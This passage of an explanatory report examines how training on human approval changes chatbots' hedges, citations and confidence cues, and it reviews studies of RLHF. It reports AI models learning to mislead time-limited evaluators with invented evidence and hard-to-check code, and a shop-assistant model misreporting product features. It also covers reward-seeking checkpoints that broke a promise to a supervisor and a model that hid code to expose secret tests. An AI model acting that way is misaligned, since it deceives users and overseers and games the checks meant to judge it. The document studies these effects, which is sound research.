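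A cue can also reverse, as complex writing did in scientific preprints. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these papers, which are posted before peer review. It measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used later publication in a journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Among papers from 2023 and 2024, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication when there were no signs of AI help, but a lower chance when the paper was AI-assisted. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

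Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. They acknowledge that they can't establish the cause, since scientists chose whether to use AI and the detection method works from abstracts alone. Some reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding machine-written rather than for weak science. The reversal holds only among AI-assisted papers, so an editor who can't tell which papers those are can't simply reverse the old rule.

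### Messages that cost nothing

A hedge or a statement of confidence takes almost no effort to write. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and they can still be informative if the sender and receiver want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's word. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe the sender as a biased expert whose message is free. In this model the expert ends up giving only a rough category, and the message is more informative when the expert's and receiver's preferences are closer.

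In an invented example, an adviser knows the probability that an answer is right, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants their trust in the answer to equal that probability, and the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the listener's actual trust and the level that person wants.

If the listener believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to each one. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would become useless. Two broad messages can still be informative, "low" for chances below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The listener sets their trust at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who knows the chance is 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, halfway between those two values, so they have no reason to prefer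 either message. Below 0.3 they do better with "low" and above it with "high", so both messages are honest. With a bias of 0.05, up to three messages can be informative. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

For a chatbot, the counterpart of this bias is the gap between the answers training rewards and the answers that would serve the reader. If training rewards sounding surer than the evidence warrants, confident wording should become less informative, though not necessarily worthless.

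In the theory, listeners know the bias and allow for it, so they may learn little but are not fooled on average. Real readers, however, may not know what training rewarded. This matters most when a cue is inverted, because it still carries information. In the last stage of the invented example, a user who knew about the reversal could catch 120 of the 200 errors by checking only the 360 unhedged answers. A user who kept following the original rule would check the 640 hedged answers and catch only 80 errors. Dilution, by contrast, leaves even a well-informed reader without a useful cue.

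### When the cue becomes a target

Cues can also fail because somebody starts selecting for them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when somebody tries to use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation. A team that picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are worse than their height suggests. Likewise, among a hundred answers, the one with the most citations may be better than average, but probably by less than its citations suggest. In extremal Goodhart, selection goes beyond the range where the correlation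 held. Two or three hedges on a page may be the mark of a careful writer, but readers can infer little from that about a page with a hedge in every sentence.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the cue and the quality share a cause, but selection acts only on the cue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training a chatbot for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. In the remaining type, adversarial Goodhart, the system being trained actively manipulates the measure. The paper judged its own 2022 models too weak to do this, but warned that more capable models might.

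None of this settles whether the answers themselves get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a benign form. They write the measure as

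*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *G* is the real goal and *ξ* is everything else that affects the measure. For a chatbot, *M* could be the approval an answer receives, *G* its quality, and *ξ* whatever pleases people without making the answer better. Optimisation means keeping only answers whose *M* exceeds some threshold, and then raising the threshold.

If *G* and *ξ* both follow bell curves and *G* varies more, quality keeps rising with the threshold. For example, if the two are independent and *G* has three times the variance of *ξ*, raising a high threshold by one point raises quality by about 0.75 points. The correlation between approval and quality among the remaining answers shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In this benign case, approval no longer helps anyone choose between two of the remaining answers, but both are probably good.

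The result changes if *ξ* has a heavy tail, meaning it is occasionally enormous. The highest approval then goes mostly to answers with a huge *ξ*, and in one example Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that quality falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. They built that example so that the largest values of *ξ* tend to come with the lowest quality. It therefore proves that the strong form is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Which form applies to a real measure depends on the shape of its tail, and they call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in practice.

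## How training on human approval learns what convinces people

People who rate chatbot answers for a developer are in much the same position as users. They have a few minutes for each answer and may not know the subject, so they fall back on the same rules of thumb. When a user accepts a wrong answer, it usually harms only that user, but when a rater accepts one, the mistake goes into the training data.

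Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. True correctness, *C*, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and establishing it can take experts with no time limit. Human judgement, *H*, is 1 if a person with limited time thinks the answer is right. The trained proxy, *r*, is the score from a reward model that imitates *H*, used because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. Developers want answers that are correct (*C*), but they collect *H* and train the language model on *r*. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers (*C* = 0) that people judge to be right (*H* = 1).

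### How a rater's shortcut becomes a model's habit

The problem starts with raters who are short of time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Hedges and citations can also sway raters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes checking as the expensive step that preference pipelines skip.

Preference data don't include the reason for a choice, so they look the same whether a rater looked up a quotation or was merely impressed by it.

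The reward model learns whatever features of the text predict which answers people choose. It can easily detect that an answer contains a quotation, but without the source it may be unable to distinguish a genuine quotation from a fake one. If people tend to choose answers with quotations, it gives higher scores for quotations in general.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how far reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. In the ideal case, with τ again setting the strength of the penalty, training ends with

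new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ),

where ∝ means "in proportion to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1.

For example, before reinforcement learning, an invented chatbot includes a supporting quotation in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.33, so a quotation is evidence that the answer is right. The reward model adds one point for any quotation. With τ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a quotation by e², or about 7.4, so quotations appear in 92% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.71. With a weaker penalty, τ at 0.25, they appear in 99% and 93%, a ratio of 0.94. The chatbot is as accurate as before in both cases, but with the weaker penalty a quotation is almost useless as a cue.

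In this example the ratio approaches 1 but never passes it, because training multiplies the odds by the same factor for right and wrong answers. A uniform preference for quotations therefore weakens the cue but doesn't reverse it. The cue could reverse if, for example, quotations impressed raters most on hard questions, where raters can't judge the content and the model is more often wrong.

Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They then generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The raters behind such scores may find agreement more supportive or share the user's mistake.

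The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. Optimisation strengthens whatever the reward already favours, so the same procedure can make a model more truthful on one question and less truthful on another.

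### Testing the loop on human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all native English speakers, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it was too long to read properly in that time. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

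The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate good arguments. They then applied reinforcement learning with two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two models.

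In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They based this on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than correctness did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49).

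Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | APPS programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

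Correctness barely changed. The false acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the later version. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the later version and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

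The evaluators' comments help explain why. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its argument could start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. After reinforcement learning, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence fitted the claim. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, which made the answer look as if it had been checked, as the 27% did in Illingworth's summary. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the "statement and statistics".

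Errors in the programs had become harder to catch in a similar way. The later version's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests, while the earlier version's typically failed the first. In one example, the later version's program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on the kind of simple tests that training had taught the model to pass.

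Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The QuALITY model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the coding model only for passing every benchmark test. Evaluators judged 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased far less than with the proxy rewards. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence also became better calibrated. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more persuasive.

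The models were small and are now old. Every evaluator had limited time and could only judge an answer right or wrong. People who had more time or expertise, or who could comment on individual steps, might be harder to mislead.

### The failed replication

The training had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and re-ran the QuALITY experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model, and gave the reward model no passage at all. They estimate that the shortened passage contained too little text to settle the question in 86–88% of cases.

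The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model couldn't check the answer, so it had little to reward except a persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up.

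According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions the shortened passages and presents its method as standard practice.

The objection is strong. Wen and colleagues showed that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its judge can't check the answers, but not that a competent developer's training would have this effect. The experiment may still resemble some real cases, such as an obscure historical question that neither the model nor the rater can answer with the information they have.

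Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers are. But that model gets only 28% of the questions wrong, so evaluators could accept at most 28 wrong answers per 100 questions. In the original experiment, the model was wrong about half the time and evaluators accepted 70% of its errors, or about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions. This comparison is rough because the 70% comes from a subset of the questions, but it suggests that better accuracy can outweigh more persuasive errors.

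For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit alone may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the programming model. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

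### When the model has the facts

A shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of missing information. Small Llama models played a shop assistant serving a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. In the assistant's instructions, the researchers said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked it, or left the matter open. They compared the models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

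Before this training, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where, according to its instructions, the product lacked it. Afterwards it did so in 67.9%. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% where the instructions didn't specify whether the product had the feature, and from 87.5% to 97.8% where the product did have it.

A customer could therefore learn much less from a "yes". The likelihood ratio of a positive claim (its probability when a product lacked the feature, divided by its probability when the product had it) rose from 0.13 to 0.69. Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim. They concluded that training had weakened the link between those probabilities and the model's answers to the customer more than it had made the probabilities less accurate.

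This is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can make a model misreport facts it has been given. It is less clear how much this happens in commercial chatbots. The shop was artificial, and a developer would normally reward more than immediate satisfaction, since a real customer can discover the missing feature and complain.

### Writing to match readers' mistakes

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, deliberately exploited readers' rules of thumb, whereas Wen and colleagues did not choose the cues their models came to use. The 4,600 participants in the 2022 study read personal profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, they guessed correctly only 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct guesses or giving them feedback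 made little difference.

Their guesses followed patterns, though. People associated the first person and mentions of family with human authors, but these were no more common in human profiles than in AI ones. They took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, but most profiles with those features were written by people. Repetitive or nonsensical text was in fact more common in AI profiles, and a simple program that used only other readers' reports of these two faults was right 58.8% of the time.

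Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the participants' guesses and used them to select AI-written profiles likely to seem human. New participants judged these profiles to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. Like a reward model, the classifiers learned from human judgements and then helped to choose the text.

The classifiers predicted participants' guesses about new profiles with only about 58% accuracy. Yet using their scores to select AI profiles raised the share that people took for human by 14 points. Even a weak proxy can have a large effect when it is used to choose among many texts.

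The participants were judging who wrote a text, not whether it was true, so the particular cues don't carry over to chatbot answers. But the experiment shows that readers' shared mistakes are regular enough for a program to learn and use. This can happen without a developer intending it, because ordinary preference data contain the same kind of information.

### Rewards that check the answer

Developers can reward correct answers instead of approved ones where a program can check the result, as with a maths problem that has a known answer, code that comes with tests, or a formal proof. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wen and colleagues' run on true correctness supports rewarding correctness. Shapira and colleagues add that a verifiable reward favours bad answers only when the check is badly specified. A reward learned from preferences can favour bad answers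 even when it represents its raters perfectly.

The method helps more when the check is more thorough. The reward that led Wen and colleagues' model to write misleading programs ran two tests on each program. The run that rewarded true correctness used the benchmark's full set, which averages 34 tests per problem. Both rewards were verifiable in that a program computed them, but only the full set gave the model much incentive to write correct code.

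Automatic grading may also teach a model to try to score well with the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this in an OpenAI model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Good behaviour isn't enough to rule this out, because a model that tries to do what users want and one that tries to score well will act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

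The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which an automated grader rewarded one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then tended towards the style its documents linked to the grader, the model was following the grader over the users.

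Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

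In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. Late in training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9% of the time. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the grader supposedly rewarded had come to matter much more.

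These were intermediate versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released, and the experiment involved no human readers, so it can't show that chatbots learn to fool their users. It does suggest that replacing human raters with a program leaves part of the problem in place. If the program has gaps, a model that follows it may pursue, in Højmark and colleagues' words, "what *looks* correct over what *is* correct". They also cite an evaluation of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

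Even if developers check the final answer perfectly, they learn little about the rest of the text. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on QuALITY and rewarded it only for choosing the answer that was actually correct, it did so more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. Developers who want the explanation, the stated confidence or the sources to be reliable have to check those as well.

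Many requests have no such check. No program can establish whether advice suits the person asking, whether a summary emphasizes the right things, or whether a tone is considerate. For these requests, the main training signal is still approval from people or from a model used in their place. Factual questions about history, health or living people do have right answers, but somebody has to look them up, and a developer can do that for only a fraction of the answers a model produces in training.

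Developers can also keep the approval signal and correct it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × agreement,

where agreement is 1 or 0 and λ is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the invented quotation example, the same approach would subtract the one point that a quotation earns. The developer must already know which bias to correct and have a reliable way to detect it, and agreement can be hard to detect when an answer only hints at it.

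Most chatbots use the same model to answer every kind of question, whatever mix of rewards it was trained on. A confident manner that raters liked in travel advice may therefore also appear in an answer about a drug dose.

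## Hedged and unhedged answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures showing whether hedged or unhedged answers deserve more doubt. In May 2026, the researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question both in full and with its subject removed, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

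The models gave about 1,170 answers and got 44% of them wrong. They hedged on 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones.

Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, so "doubt hedged answers" was a better rule for judging a single answer than "doubt unhedged answers". But a missing hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. Its likelihood ratio was 75.3/88.9, or 0.85, which lowers the chance of an error only from 44% to 40%.

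The rule that correctly treated hedged answers as less reliable still missed most of the errors. A reader who checked all of the roughly 200 hedged answers would have found about 128 mistakes, compared with 89 in a random 200. The other 390 or so mistakes, 75.3% of the total, were in unhedged answers.

Some people may distrust confident answers because most of the errors they have caught sounded confident. One of the engineering students in Abu Dhabi said the same of hallucinations. The observation is true, but it doesn't help to pick out wrong answers, because most correct answers sound confident too.

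AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a sign separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Scores range from 0.5 for a useless sign to 1 for a perfect one. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer had a hedge, and in 8% only the right one did. The other 70% were ties, so the score is about 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. When Sadi and colleagues also separated out emphatic wording such as "definitely", they got 0.56.

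Hedges were a weaker sign of error when the question lacked its subject, even though errors were more common there. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed what the user meant. Of these guesses, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% of the answers to complete questions. The models hedged on 27.3% of the wrong guesses, slightly more than the 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, but their hedging on right answers doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The likelihood ratio therefore fell from about 2.7 to 1.7. Only 27 of the 471 guesses mentioned the missing information or the subject the model had assumed.

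These figures depend on the set-up. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges. Across the five models, none of which was a leading commercial model, the share of errors without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Instructions can greatly affect how well a model's hedging tracks its accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked models hard factual questions and used a small program trained on people's ratings to convert each answer's wording into a confidence score. With a plain question, the AUROC was 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. Telling the models to hedge if uncertain raised it only to 0.53 for GPT-5, but to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.

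Asking for a percentage gave the opposite result. GPT-5's stated percentages scored 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4's scored 0.49, which is no better than a coin toss. Both models are now old, but their results show that the same way of asking can work with one chatbot and fail with another.

### One phrase with several meanings

A hedge is easier to use if it means roughly the same thing each time. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions, without assuming that models use "perhaps" as people do. If a model consistently wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly sure, readers could still learn what it meant by the word.

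For each phrase, model and set of questions, they calculated the *marker internal confidence*:

marker internal confidence = average confidence of the model in the sentences that contain the phrase.

The model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by having it answer the same question several more times and taking the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. Suppose a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and out of ten new answers for each, eight, seven and six don't contradict it. The marker internal confidence of "I think" is the average, 0.7.

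Liu and Cohan used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrases. On questions from the same set, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On questions from a different set, they were off by 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error grew from 0.11 to 0.26.

A model can have a small error because its phrases differ little in confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but it was also one of the two models whose phrases differed least from one another in confidence. If "probably" and "possibly" both go with a confidence of about 0.9, the confidence is easy to predict from either word, but the reader learns nothing from which one the model used.

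Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, partly because the researchers counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When "no hedge" was left out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. With these models, a reader can learn more from whether an answer is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

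The meanings may shift partly because models hedge relative to the task. For all 13 models, the same phrase tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. "I think" might then mark a claim that the model would repeat nine times out of ten on easy questions but only six on hard ones. A user who learned what the phrase meant from everyday questions would trust it too much on obscure ones.

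Models also have trouble putting a known probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts and asked them to choose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast. But their choices didn't reliably track the probability, and could also be affected by the topic, which ranged from cancer to restaurants. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't fix the problem. Even a model with a good estimate of its own reliability may therefore describe it badly.

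### How readers respond

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 Americans the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", to hard questions about capital cities. Participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and about as often when the opening gave no sign of confidence, as in "The answer is". When the opening contained a hedge, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

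These effects are much larger than the one Warren and colleagues found when they labelled answers with high or low confidence, which moved accuracy ratings by only 0.15 points out of 5. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues' participants saw only the opening words, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants saw a whole answer.

In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedges on complete answers. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants still followed some wrong answers, so the hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

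Hedging can also increase trust. A medium level of expressed uncertainty did so in an experiment by Zhengtao Xu and colleagues, cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025). The added trust helps readers if moderately hedged answers are in fact more reliable. But if a developer trains a model on users' trust, the training rewards moderate hedging on every answer, right or wrong, which would make such hedging a less useful sign of reliability.

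How often readers rely on confident openings also varies by language. Rathi and colleagues recruited speakers of English and one other language, 45 for each language pair, and gave them the same kind of task in both languages. Participants relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, hedged far more in Japanese than in English. The same people relied more on hedged openings in Japanese, although the extra hedging should have made them more careful. This makes sense if hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese, because a phrase that speakers use all the time is a weak sign of doubt.

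To estimate the overall risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident openings by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong. The result was 7.5% for English (66% × 11.3%) and 11.7% for Japanese (79% × 14.9%). These estimates are rough because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions in many subjects.

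Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to judge how likely an AI thought its answer was to be correct. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in strongly hedged answers than most of the other groups did. Japanese speakers perceived less confidence in the most confident answers than any other group did. This is hard to reconcile with the high reliance that Rathi and colleagues found in Japanese, though Terranova and colleagues had only seven to ten raters per language. People may also rely on an answer without believing that the AI is very sure of it.

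Feedback helps readers adjust, but not equally in both directions. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. After each round, they learned whether they had chosen well. When Marvin was confident only on right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

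For a second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then used hedges and confidence correctly. These players chose correctly in 86% of the later rounds. A third group saw five hedged right answers early on and recovered to 98%. The players who had seen confident wrong answers also relied on hedged answers more often than people in the first experiment (9% versus 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. A few confident errors had apparently made both Marvin's hedges and its confidence less useful to them. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of players in case they weren't trying.

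### What training does to hedges

The hypothetical chatbot from earlier gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong. Initially, it hedges on 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The table shows how three kinds of further training could change its hedging if its accuracy stayed the same.

- Approval training penalises all hedges equally and cuts the odds of a hedge to a tenth.
- Imitation of hedged prose adds a hedge to 60% of the answers that had none, regardless of whether they are right.
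- Training tied to the model's confidence raises hedging on wrong answers to 70% and leaves it at 10% on right ones.

| | At first | Approval | Imitation | Tied to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 30% | 4.1% | 72% | 70% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 10% | 1.1% | 64% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hedge | 3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 7 |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 43% | 48% | 22% | 64% |
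| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 16% | 19.5% | 16% | 8% |

After approval training, the few remaining hedges are still a good warning, but an unhedged answer is about as likely to be wrong as any other. After imitation, a hedge is little evidence of an error. Unhedged answers are as reliable as before, but their number falls from 860 to 344.

### Training on approval

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that approval training discourages hedging. In four public collections of preference data, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. When one text had a hedge and the other was plain, raters chose the hedged one 9% less often. They also chose emphatically confident text slightly less often than plain text. Raters thus preferred plain text, which readers in the reliance experiment treated as a sign of certainty.

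A public reward model trained on these collections was much more one-sided. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the usual formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that a person would pick the plain version more than 99% of the time. The actual raters were far less consistent. The test may exaggerate the bias, because the researchers scored fragments such as "I think it's", without the name of a city, and such answers are rare in reward models' training data.

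Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. An intermediate version of GPT-3, trained only by imitation, still produced more hedges than expressions of certainty. This points to RLHF as the cause but doesn't prove it, since the developers may have changed other things between versions. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

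More recent results are less clear-cut. Terranova and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which have had some post-training, across five model families. The confidence that the tuned models stated, in words or percentages, matched their accuracy better than the base models' did. But their token probabilities, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers before writing one, matched it worse. Post-training can therefore make the confidence that users see more accurate while making the internal probabilities less accurate. Part of the improvement may be because tuned models are better at following an instruction to state their confidence.

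Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, deliberately tried to cause the damage. He trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it. Hedging earned 0.2 points, and confident wording earned up to 0.5 more. He then tested the model on 1,000 exam questions.

Sahoo measured the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a version trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. The sycophantic model's error was not statistically significantly different from either of the others (p = 0.38 and 0.41), despite the paper's title.

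The result doesn't show that approval training is harmless, either. The training was short, and the model already tended to correct the planted answers, so the reward may not have changed it much. Sahoo also measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions rather than hedges in the model's wording. A model's wording could become less honest while those probabilities stayed the same, as seems to have happened to some extent with Liang and colleagues' shop assistant.

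### Imitating hedged prose

A person who writes "probably" in an example answer is expressing their own doubt. A model trained on the example can learn which topics and kinds of writing call for "probably", but the example contains no information about what the model knows. If a volcano expert writes example answers without hedges, the model may also omit hedges when it writes about volcanoes it barely encountered in training.

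*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) looked for hesitant wording without clear grounds in 75 essays by four AI models and 150 written by people. It distinguished "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, from "performed hesitancy", such as remarks about how complex a matter is. The AI essays contained 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice as many as essays by human experts (0.057) or non-experts (0.058). Of the AI essays, 24% ended without a resolution, compared with 2.7% of the experts' essays and 8% of the non-experts'.

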